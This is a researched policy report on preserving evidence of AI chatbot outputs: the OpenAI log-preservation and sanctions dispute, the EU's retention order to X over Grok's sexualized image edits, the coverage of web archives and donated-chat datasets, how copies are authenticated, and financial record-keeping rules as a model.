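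The more serious charge is that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after Wang told it to stop. The publishers had agreed on which conversations would go into the sample. They allege that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of them, or 5%, because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, the replacements make up roughly 9% of the sample, though elsewhere in the motion the publishers put the total at more than two million, or 10%.

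Replacing 9% of a sample can skew it if the missing conversations differ from the rest, and people don't delete chats at random. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more eager to delete the conversation than someone who had asked for a recipe. The publishers' expert also concluded that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages while answering. Those conversations are especially important to the publishers because neither of the two older collections contains any.

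Monaco's testimony is blacked out, but the publishers interpret it to mean that OpenAI considered complying with the May order, decided it would be hard and took no steps. Their interpretation is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement in October 2025 that it was still storing user data from April to September under legal hold. Both could be partly true if the company saved most newly deleted data but missed some older chats. Without making a finding, Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

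OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion pieces of text masked, an average of about 950 per conversation. It had used an AI tool to find private details and had added further layers of masking, which it described as "intentionally robust." At a hearing in January 2026, Wang called the result "mind boggling" and the data "unusable," according to the transcript that the publishers quote.

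OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say it still masks some of their names and web addresses, which they need to search for. This is their best-supported complaint, since the judge criticized the first version in open court and OpenAI then replaced it.

The undisclosed collection of 78 million conversations came from Project Giraffe, an internal effort in which OpenAI built tools to study copying. The publishers allege that OpenAI could search these conversations, and had done so, while telling the court it had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content. They also allege that OpenAI's own lawyers knew this. If the allegations are true, much of the eight months the two sides spent negotiating a sample was unnecessary.

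This charge also matters to people who had nothing to do with the case. The publishers had wanted OpenAI to search each month's logs before deleting them, but in January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it lacked the technology to keep only the conversations that mentioned their work. With a working search, Wang could have ordered OpenAI to keep the matching chats and let it erase everyone else's. The court had to decide how broad its order should be when only OpenAI knew what its tools could do.

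The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample, to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, and to tell the jury so. They also want their legal costs. They have not asked for sanctions against Microsoft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its opposition in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. OpenAI also considers the disputed conduct routine in a heavily fought case and believes the publishers have mischaracterized events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI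 Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

OpenAI gave more specific answers in earlier letters, which the publishers quote to attack them. It wrote that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that matched the publishers' request. It has also said that the 78 million conversations came from the same body of data as the sample of 20 million, so they were not a new source. In May 2026 it told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the larger set since April 2025, on a machine it had set up for them to examine training data.

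The answer about the search tool could well be accurate, since a program that checks 78 million prepared conversations may be no use on tens of billions of compressed ones. The court would still have to decide whether OpenAI should have told it about the smaller collection. The answer about inspection is harder to accept. If the conversations had been available for a year, OpenAI had not hidden them in the ordinary sense, but it had spent months opposing their release, partly on privacy grounds. Its lawyers may not have known what its engineers had put on the machine.

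OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its staff's extensive use of OpenAI's models, and says nobody disputed this in court. In November 2024, the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the inspection machines. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to the machine, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the newspaper only had to run its searches again.

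The privacy argument is serious whatever OpenAI's motives were. Suppose that in June 2025 a woman asked ChatGPT about a miscarriage and deleted the chat that evening, relying on the company's promise to erase it within 30 days. OpenAI would have had to keep it because of a newspaper's copyright claim, even though she was not a party to the case and had no practical say in it. Removing her name would help, but someone might still recognize her from what she had written.

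This objection is strong against the May 2025 order, which covered everybody with an ordinary account, but weaker against the sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI removed personal details from the sample and gave the publishers access under controls meant to stop them from copying or printing anything not directly relevant. Wang and the Times both pointed out that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit. OpenAI fairly replies that Anthropic's choice sets no precedent, but the choice does suggest that production on this scale is workable.

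The court has ruled on one related matter, finding that Monaco was poorly prepared for his first deposition and that a pattern of objections by OpenAI's lawyers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. It ordered a second session, which took place in April 2026 and supplied much of the material for the motion.

The court appears not to have ruled on the sanctions motion by early December 2026. OpenAI's running list of the main filings goes up to the end of October and includes no decision, though the company chooses what to put on it. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on September 4, OpenAI asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial.

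### The European Commission's order to X

The European order arose from a scandal that began around the turn of 2026, when X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request. LexisNexis reports that an "edit image" button let them type prompts such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes," and that some of the people pictured were children. Outsiders counted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

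On January 8, the European Commission announced that X had to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had doubts about X's compliance with the law and might ask to see the documents, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

The Commission enforces the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) against very large online platforms. To monitor compliance under Article 72, it can demand access to a platform's databases and algorithms and order the platform to keep all documents the Commission considers necessary for checking compliance, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. The Commission most likely used this retention power, although Regnier's reported remarks don't name the article.

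The Commission could order X to keep its Grok records without a lawsuit, a judge or even an open investigation into Grok. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive measure. The formal investigation came 18 days later, on January 26, so X had to keep its records before the Commission announced what it would be investigating. The publishers in New York, by comparison, waited more than sixteen months for an order.

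The January 2026 order extended an earlier one. In January 2025 the Commission had told X to keep information about future changes to its recommender system, the software that decides which posts people see. JURIST's *European Commission requests information from X under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives the end date of that order as December 31, 2025. The Commission announced the extension eight days later, in the middle of the image scandal, and it is unclear whether X was under any specific order during those days. Even while the earlier order was in force, it probably did not cover a chatbot that edits photographs, because it was about recommendations.

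The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Emails and test results may be more useful here than the images, because an image that proves Grok undressed someone can't show whether anyone at X had warned that this would happen.

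Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." If anyone at X thought otherwise, the evidence would be in the internal documents that the Commission told the company to keep. The order cannot preserve a proper risk assessment if X never wrote one, but the lack of one would support the Commission's case.

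The order's scope could still be disputed. The Commission addressed it to the platform X, but xAI developed Grok and offers it in several forms. Vergnolle argues that each form is either part of X's service or closely enough related to fall under the same duties. X might disagree, for example about the records of the separate Grok app. Regnier's phrase "all internal documents and data" is broad, but it doesn't specify whether X must store every prompt and image.

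Outsiders also have no way to check whether X has complied. The publishers in New York learned about the replaced conversations because they received a sample, hired an expert and questioned an employee under oath. Nobody outside the Commission can make similar checks in the X investigation, so if records have gone missing, the public may not find out until the Commission publishes a decision, and perhaps not even then.

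When Vergnolle wrote on December 3, 2026, the investigation was still unresolved and the order was due to expire in four weeks. The Commission extended its previous order and could extend this one. If it doesn't, X could return to its usual deletion schedule unless another duty to preserve records applies. One may well apply, since xAI faces lawsuits in the United States over Grok, and the American duty to preserve has no fixed end date. But that duty would protect only evidence relevant to those lawsuits, which may not include everything European regulators want.

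### How much an order can save

An order cannot restore chats that were already deleted, but it may help someone estimate what they contained. In the OpenAI case, the court ordered what the publishers call a "spoliation sampling exercise," in which OpenAI searched tables of recent logs that it had held beyond the usual 30 days. If people delete the same sorts of chats from one year to the next, a sample of recent deletions gives some idea of what disappeared before the order. The method would be risky where the system had changed, for example after OpenAI added its filter against copying. The publishers describe the result in their motion, but that passage is blacked out.

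Most of the evidence the publishers can now read did not depend on the preservation order. The sample of 20 million came from conversations OpenAI had mostly kept anyway, and the 88 million came from collections it had built for its own use. The order may have mattered most for chats that users deleted in the summer of 2025, which are at the center of the dispute over compliance. The order kept millions of people's deleted chats for longer, and the benefit to the case is uncertain.

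A person harmed by a chatbot would usually need a much narrower order than the publishers, who did not know which of many billions of conversations contained their articles. The family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot can normally name the account and the months that matter, so the developer can save that account's history and keep deleting everyone else's. The family may not need a judge at first, because under the American rule a lawyer's letter can put the company on notice of a likely lawsuit, which starts its duty to keep the relevant records. But the letter has to arrive while the chat still exists, and in a case like the bromide poisoning it could easily come too late.

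## How much outside archives capture

An outside archive can keep evidence after the developer and the platform have deleted theirs, but only if someone copied the output while it was available. Outsiders have six common ways of getting a copy.

| Method | How it works | Outputs it can reach | Outputs it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawling | A program follows links and saves the pages it finds | Public web pages and some public posts | Anything behind a login; pages deleted between visits |
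| Capture on request | A person submits a web address and a service saves the page at once | Any public page that someone thinks to save | Pages nobody submitted in time |
| Share links | A user publishes a chat at a web address and others copy it | Chats that users chose to publish | All other chats |
| Donated conversations | Users give researchers their chat histories, or use a chatbot that records them for research | Volunteers' private and personalized chats | Everyone else's chats; chats a volunteer had already deleted |
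| Scripted querying | Researchers send prompts automatically and store the answers | New answers to the researchers' own prompts | What the system told anyone else |
| Incident databases | Editors or software collect reports of harm | Outputs that reporters described | Harm that nobody reported |

A private chat about someone's medication is out of reach for all of these methods unless the user shares or donates it.

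### Public pages and posts

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, runs the best-known web archive, the Wayback Machine. Its crawlers save a dated copy of a page and come back later. If a company publishes a chatbot's answer and deletes it between two visits, the Archive has no copy of it.

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) reports that a quarter of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were no longer accessible by October 2023. Pew also collected a large sample of public tweets as people posted them, then checked for three months whether each was still visible. Nearly one in five disappeared, half of them within six days, so a crawler that visited once a month would have missed many of them. Pew did this work before chatbots posted much on the platform, so the figures are only a baseline for chatbot posts. Posts that embarrass a company may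 well disappear faster.

Users can request a capture instead of waiting for an archive to reach a page. Harvard's law library runs Perma.cc, which saves a page as soon as a user submits its address and gives the copy a permanent link. Courts and law journals use these links in citations. The service suits a single public post or shared chat, provided someone realizes the page matters before it is deleted.

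The Wayback Machine became less thorough in 2025. Nieman Lab's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* counted 1.2 million saved copies of 100 major news homepages between January 1 and May 15, but only 148,628 between May 17 and October 1, a fall of 87% between two periods of almost equal length. Nieman Lab attributes this to a "breakdown" in archiving projects, so the drop doesn't measure how many sites have blocked the Internet Archive.

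Sites are also blocking the Internet Archive, mainly because publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from it as training data. In an analysis of 1,167 news sites, 241 barred at least one of the Archive's four crawlers. Many of them belong to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. By May 2026, Nieman Lab had found more than 340 local American news sites that limited the Archive's access, a count publicized by Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). The two counts can't be compared to measure growth, although Techdirt wrote that the number had "soared," because the first covered several countries and the second covered only local American sites.

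The Internet Archive responds that it built the Wayback Machine for human readers and that it limits and monitors automated access. But Reddit also blocks the crawler, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), so the Wayback Machine would probably hold little of another experiment like the one the Zurich researchers ran there. The Guardian allows the crawler but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface.

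Some of the blocked pages could be AI outputs. In August 2023 USA Today Co., then called Gannett, paused an experiment with AI-written reports on high school sports after readers mocked them. If a publisher that blocks the Archive published such reports today and then corrected them, outsiders might have no copy of the originals.

The blocks also threaten incident databases, which depend heavily on news reports. Nobody appears to have published a count of dead links in these databases, but Pew's figures suggest that links to older reports will often fail. A database that stores the text of each report, as the AI Incident Database does, is better protected than one that stores only links.

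Researchers can collect far more by taking posts directly from a platform, but they don't always make the text available to others. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok on X between March and early October 2025. They published only the posts' ID numbers and some annotations, so anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from X again and can't recover deleted posts this way. They withheld the text to comply with X's terms and respect people's right to have their posts forgotten.

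Migliarini and colleagues' sample also has gaps. They roughly halved their rate of collection in July, the month of Grok's antisemitic posts, while they tested their software. An automated filter then found no identity attacks among the Grok replies they had collected. They warn that moderators may have removed the worst failures before the researchers could collect them, and they treat their toxicity rate of 0.09% as a lower bound.

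### Conversations that users donate

WildChat is the best-known public collection of one-to-one chats. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put two free chatbots online, one based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account but had to agree to publication. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the second of two consent notices: "I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first full release contained 1,054,528 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *WildChat* (2024).

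These people were probably not typical ChatGPT users. *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that the arrangement may have attracted sensitive or forbidden requests. Some users may also have held back because they knew researchers were recording them. The later data also contains a lot of traffic that doesn't look like people chatting, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of it.

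*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the larger version of WildChat has about 4.7 million conversations, but that its public copy leaves out 1.54 million that the creators classed as toxic. There are good reasons not to publish these, but they could be the most useful part for someone looking for evidence of harm. WildChat also collected its conversations through a research website, without ChatGPT's memory of past chats, so it can't show how the personalized product behaved.

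Asking people for their real ChatGPT histories gets much closer to actual use. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries. The participants used the right of access in EU privacy law to get their data from OpenAI, and received $5 for donating their conversations. The 138,231 conversations averaged six exchanges, against 2.6 for a comparable group of heavy WildChat users.

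A larger donation came from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes how the volunteers exported their histories and a program on each person's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The set contains 202,590 conversations.

To look for unsafe medical advice, the same researchers then picked out 15,555 health conversations and had a Google model rate ChatGPT's answers (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*). About one conversation in five contained a high-risk answer. In one case, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease.

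For 5,657 of these conversations, the researchers also gave the Google model a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations it had rated safe without the profile then counted as high-risk. Fasting advice, for instance, may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer last month. A screenshot or share link of the later chat would omit the ulcer, so even an accurate copy could make bad advice look harmless.

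The ratings came from an AI judge, not a doctor, and they measure risk rather than injury. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each. This is decent support for the flagged cases, but it doesn't cover the ones the judge missed. The exports also included the name of the model behind each answer, which the physicians in the bromide case had to guess, so the researchers could compare versions. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it.

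Donation works better for measuring behavior than for preserving proof of a particular incident. The volunteers were paid online workers, and an export can't include a chat that its owner has erased. Some collections are also temporary. Karnam and colleagues, for example, will delete their data within three years of the project's end and don't share it with third parties.

Researchers who can't get real conversations can generate their own by querying a system with scripts. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European nonprofits, repeatedly asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about Swiss and German elections in 2023 and found factual errors in about a third of the answers. If the researchers save the date and settings, a test like this can establish how a system behaved in a given week, even after the company changes it, but it can't prove what the system told a particular voter.

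### Counting Grok's images before X removed them

Three outside groups sampled the images Grok posted on X around the turn of 2026, when users were asking it to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics reported its results in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made its own estimate, as did The New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

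| Group | Dates of the images examined | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; no estimate of a total |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% sexualized, or about 3 million |
| The New York Times | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |

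To estimate totals from its sample of 20,000 images, CCDH needed a count of all the images Grok had posted, and it used about 4.6 million. It had classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized, which scales up to 3,002,712. It also found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Times got its total, 4.4 million over nine days, from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X.

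Those totals are estimates. With a random sample of this size, chance alone gives the 3 million figure a 95% margin of error of about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could affect the total more than sampling error. CCDH used an OpenAI model to sort the images, and Red Hot Cyber reports that the model scored 95% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. If the model labeled 5% too many images as sexualized, the total would be about 150,000 too high, five times the margin of error from sampling. CCDH's staff checked every image the model had flagged as showing a child, which removes false alarms but can't find images of children that the model missed.

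The three percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH counted men, women and children, and included swimwear, while the Times counted only women. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times' 41%. The definitions and dates don't match exactly, but agreement this close makes it unlikely that any of the groups was badly wrong about the scale.

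CCDH didn't look at the prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images Grok had invented. However, the OECD incident database entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Many surely were, but CCDH's data can't establish that all of them were.

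The timing of collection made a large difference to the estimate. By January 15, only 29 of the 101 images of children were still on X, Holyrood reports. Checking the same sample for the first time that day would have given an estimate of about 6,700 images instead of 23,000. Repeated sampling can also test whether a company has fixed a problem. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that AI Forensics' figure had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14, though Grok's own website and app could still produce more explicit images.

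Outsiders can't legally keep everything they find. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in Britain, the United States and many other countries, and British law also covers realistic computer-made images. AI Forensics passed suspected images to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organization whose reports platforms must prioritize under EU law. In Britain, the government has designated the Internet Watch Foundation to deal with such material. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in early January the foundation found clearly illegal images on the dark web that users there attributed to Grok, but found none from Grok on X.

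When a post contains a child abuse image, an ordinary archive can keep the post's address, its date, the prompt and perhaps a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes). The image itself must stay with the authorities or the platform. American law requires a platform that reports such images to the national clearinghouse to preserve them for a year.

### Showing that a copy is genuine

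Forging a screenshot of a chat can take less than a minute. Web browsers include developer tools that let users change the text of a page on their own screen, so a person can open a real ChatGPT conversation, replace the answer and take a screenshot. The logo, typeface and layout will be real, and the image file will contain no trace of editing. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out an earlier message in which the user told the chatbot what to say.

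A share link is harder to fake, since the chat appears on the developer's own website, normally with the earlier messages. What else it shows depends on the company. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 shared chats from five services. Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats included the time of each message and the model version, while shared Claude chats included neither. The link may also leave out the user's settings and saved memories, and the user or developer can take it down.

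If a neutral service captures a page before it is deleted, no interested party controls the only copy. The capture proves that the page showed certain content at a certain time, but not that the content is true. If somebody posts a forged screenshot on X and the Wayback Machine saves the post, the archive will hold an accurate copy of the forged screenshot. Similarly, a timestamp, even the cryptographic kind discussed later, shows only that a file existed by a given date.

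Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017) showed in *Rewriting History* that an attacker could change how some archived pages in the Wayback Machine appeared to a reader without breaking into the archive. American courts do accept Wayback Machine copies as evidence, usually with supporting testimony. In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the use of some copies after an Internet Archive employee had explained to the jury how the system worked.

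People who investigate war crimes from online videos and posts faced these problems well before chatbots became common. The Berkeley Protocol, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN Human Rights Office first published in 2020, sets standards for their work. Under the protocol, investigators should save a page's address, its source code, an image of the full page and any embedded files. They should also record who collected the material and when, compute a hash, keep the original unaltered and note everyone who handles it afterward.

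The protocol works well for a public post by a chatbot. For a private chat, the developer may be the only one who holds some of the context an investigator needs.

### Shared ChatGPT links in search engines

If a neutral archive can open a link to a chat, strangers may find it too. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who created a share link could tick a box that let search engines find the chat. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 of these conversations, including some about mental health and relationships. OpenAI withdrew the option almost immediately, called it a short-lived experiment and worked to remove the chats from search results.

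By then outsiders had copies that OpenAI had no power to delete. In August 404 Media reported that a researcher had saved nearly 100,000 of the chats, and the Dutch investigator Henk van Ess found more than 100,000 in the Wayback Machine. Being outside a company's control makes an archive valuable when the company wants to hide something, but here it worked against people who had made a mistake with a checkbox.

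*ShareChat* raises a similar problem. The researchers used the Wayback Machine to find links, then opened the pages and automatically removed names, phone numbers and other personal details. Yan and colleagues say users shared these chats voluntarily. That is true, but someone who sent a link to a friend might still be surprised to find the conversation in a public dataset.

Archives of shared conversations can compromise people's privacy and still be unrepresentative. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in *ShareChat*, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, probably in part because people share conversations they are comfortable with. An archive could limit the harm to privacy by restricting access and accepting removal requests from the person in the chat but not from the chatbot's developer. It would then have to check who made each request, which is difficult if it has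 already removed the names.

### Legal limits on collecting

OpenAI's terms of use forbid people to extract outputs automatically, and X's terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of pages. Since late 2024, X's terms have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day. Researchers who break such terms can lose their accounts or be sued. X sued CCDH in 2023 over data it had collected for research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when Conger and colleagues published their Grok estimates in January 2026.

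Copyright is less of an obstacle to archiving AI outputs than to archiving news articles, because American law does not grant copyright to material that an AI system made without a human author. The prompts, and the photographs people upload with them, may still be copyrighted.

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, so that they can study risks to society. American law gives researchers no such right. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help it detect accounts that promote "nudify" apps. According to Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, X refused with a sentence it had sent to many other applicants, which said that the application had failed to show a link to the risks named in the law. AlgorithmWatch complained and got no answer.

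Apple and Google made it fairly easy to access their app stores' data. Meta required researchers to accept rules that Marsh thought made it harder to report abusive content. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Grok's image editing began soon afterward, and outsiders had to count the images using whatever access they could get.

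A separate part of Article 40 lets approved researchers request data that isn't public, and its detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The application process is too slow to catch posts before they disappear, and the law is meant for research on broad risks, so it would be little help to a family looking for one conversation.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. U.S. senators have repeatedly introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would protect researchers who safeguard privacy when collecting public data from social media.

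Platforms object that scraping exposes users' personal information and that a company can't easily tell a researcher from someone gathering training data or planning a scam. They often point to Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. This objection is fair against bulk copying but much less convincing when volunteers hand over their own records. Facebook has used it in that case too. In 2021 it shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of consenting volunteers, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission replied that the settlement did not require Facebook to do this.

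## What record-keeping rules in finance have shown

US law requires stockbrokers to keep business records for fixed periods, whether or not anyone has complained. A similar rule for chatbots could have preserved the conversation in the bromide case. Finance has had such rules for decades, and they have been better at preventing people from altering records than at making sure every message enters the archive.

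### How Rule 17a-4 works

The main American rule is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It applies to broker-dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. A companion rule lists the records a firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them. The retention periods below come from the current text in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

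| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Core trading and account records, such as the daily list of trades | 6 years |
| Business communications, sent and received | 3 years |
| Terms of a customer's account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm |

A firm must keep trading records and communications somewhere easy to reach for the first two years. If it leaves the business, it must still keep its old records until their retention periods end.

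The rule on communications is the most similar to a rule on AI transcripts. It covers everything a firm sends or receives "relating to its business as such," including internal memos. A firm must keep an email recommending a bond, but not one about lunch. The duty begins as soon as a message exists, so nobody has to guess whether it will matter in a dispute.

In 1997 the SEC allowed broker-dealers to keep required records electronically, but only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many") storage. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2022), broker-dealers have long seen little benefit in WORM records. Their working systems change throughout the day, so many firms had to make a separate, unalterable copy just for inspectors.

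The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* explains that in 2022 the agency kept WORM as an option and added an alternative. A firm may now use storage that allows changes if the system keeps a complete audit trail. If a broker changes a note on a customer's account from "declined the fund" to "agreed to the fund," the system must record the change, its time and the broker's identity, and keep enough information to re-create the original note. The same applies if the broker deletes the note.

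The audit trail does not have to cover everything that happens on a firm's computers. For example, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), it covers the daily list of trades but not each interim version as trades come in during the day.

Regulators also need a way to get the records if the firm won't cooperate. Someone must sign a promise to give them the records, and to download the files if the firm fails to do so. Before 2022, the signer had to be an outside company with its own access. It can now be a senior executive of the firm, who may name up to two officers and three specialists to help. That is cheaper for the firm, but it makes the regulator's access to the evidence less independent of the firm. If another company stores the records on its servers, that company must file its own promise not to obstruct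 an inspection.

The European Union's equivalent is Article 16(7) of its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). Investment firms must record phone calls and keep electronic messages that relate to client orders, even if no trade follows. They must keep these records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. Firms must tell clients in advance that they will be recorded, and clients can ask for a copy of their own conversations. Rule 17a-4 gives access rights to regulators, not customers, so a customer with a complaint usually has to get the records through arbitration or a lawsuit.

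### Why the duty starts before an investigation

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in late 2001. According to the Supreme Court's 2005 opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, Enron was in trouble and Andersen already expected lawsuits when an Andersen partner urged staff on October 10, 2001, to follow the firm's document policy. The partner said it would be "great" if the firm destroyed something under the normal policy and a lawsuit arrived the next day.

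On October 19 Enron sent Andersen a copy of an SEC letter requesting information. Andersen's Enron team then destroyed large quantities of paper and electronic files. The shredding stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, by which time the firm had almost ceased to exist. The trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, or that it had a particular official proceeding in mind.

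The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not started. Another part of the act requires auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for five years, and the SEC extended that period to seven.

The retention period for auditors applies whatever the motive for destroying a file. If the law requires seven years, shredding after one is a violation. For the criminal offense, a prosecutor has to prove why somebody destroyed the file, and a policy of routine deletion gives that person an innocent explanation. A chatbot developer that erases every deleted chat within 30 days is unlikely to be obstructing anyone, and the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit normally starts only when the lawsuit is foreseeable. Neither the offense nor that duty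 would stop a developer from erasing a chat in good faith before anyone knew of the harm.

### Messages that never reached the archive

A storage system can protect only what enters it. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million and admitted that its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email between 2018 and 2020. The firm had kept none of these messages. Some of the people responsible for enforcing its policy on such messages had broken it.

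That settlement began a sweep that lasted until January 2025. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, count roughly 100 actions against broker-dealers, investment advisers and other firms. The SEC counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, an average of about $24 million each. Penalties varied widely, and those in the last batch ranged from $600,000 to $12 million.

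The SEC now regards most of this as a mistake. In an April 2026 statement, it wrote that the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and called them a misallocation of resources and a misreading of the law (reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

The SEC's cases against firms for failing to keep messages were a poor test of whether the missing messages hid wrongdoing, because the SEC did not have to prove what was in them and nobody can read the ones that employees deleted. JPMorgan also admitted that its failures had delayed, and sometimes permanently prevented, investigators' access to evidence in several other investigations. Still, the SEC could read many surviving messages on employees' phones, and if unrecorded chats had routinely hidden fraud, more of it would probably have turned up in three years of cases. The cases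 showed that firms were losing records on a large scale, but not that the lost records concealed much wrongdoing.

The SEC has continued to pursue one case with a more direct link to misconduct. It alleges that brokers at Arete Wealth Management recommended an oil and gas investment that turned out to be a fraud, and used text messages to hide these recommendations from their firm. Arete argued that the phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce and that the whole industry had the same problem. On February 27, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the records charge. The judge found it easy to classify texts about customers and investments as broker-dealer business, and wrote that misconduct is not necessarily excused "simply because it recurs." But the judge dismissed a separate theory that hiding the conduct in text messages was itself securities fraud, and the remaining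 allegations are unproven.

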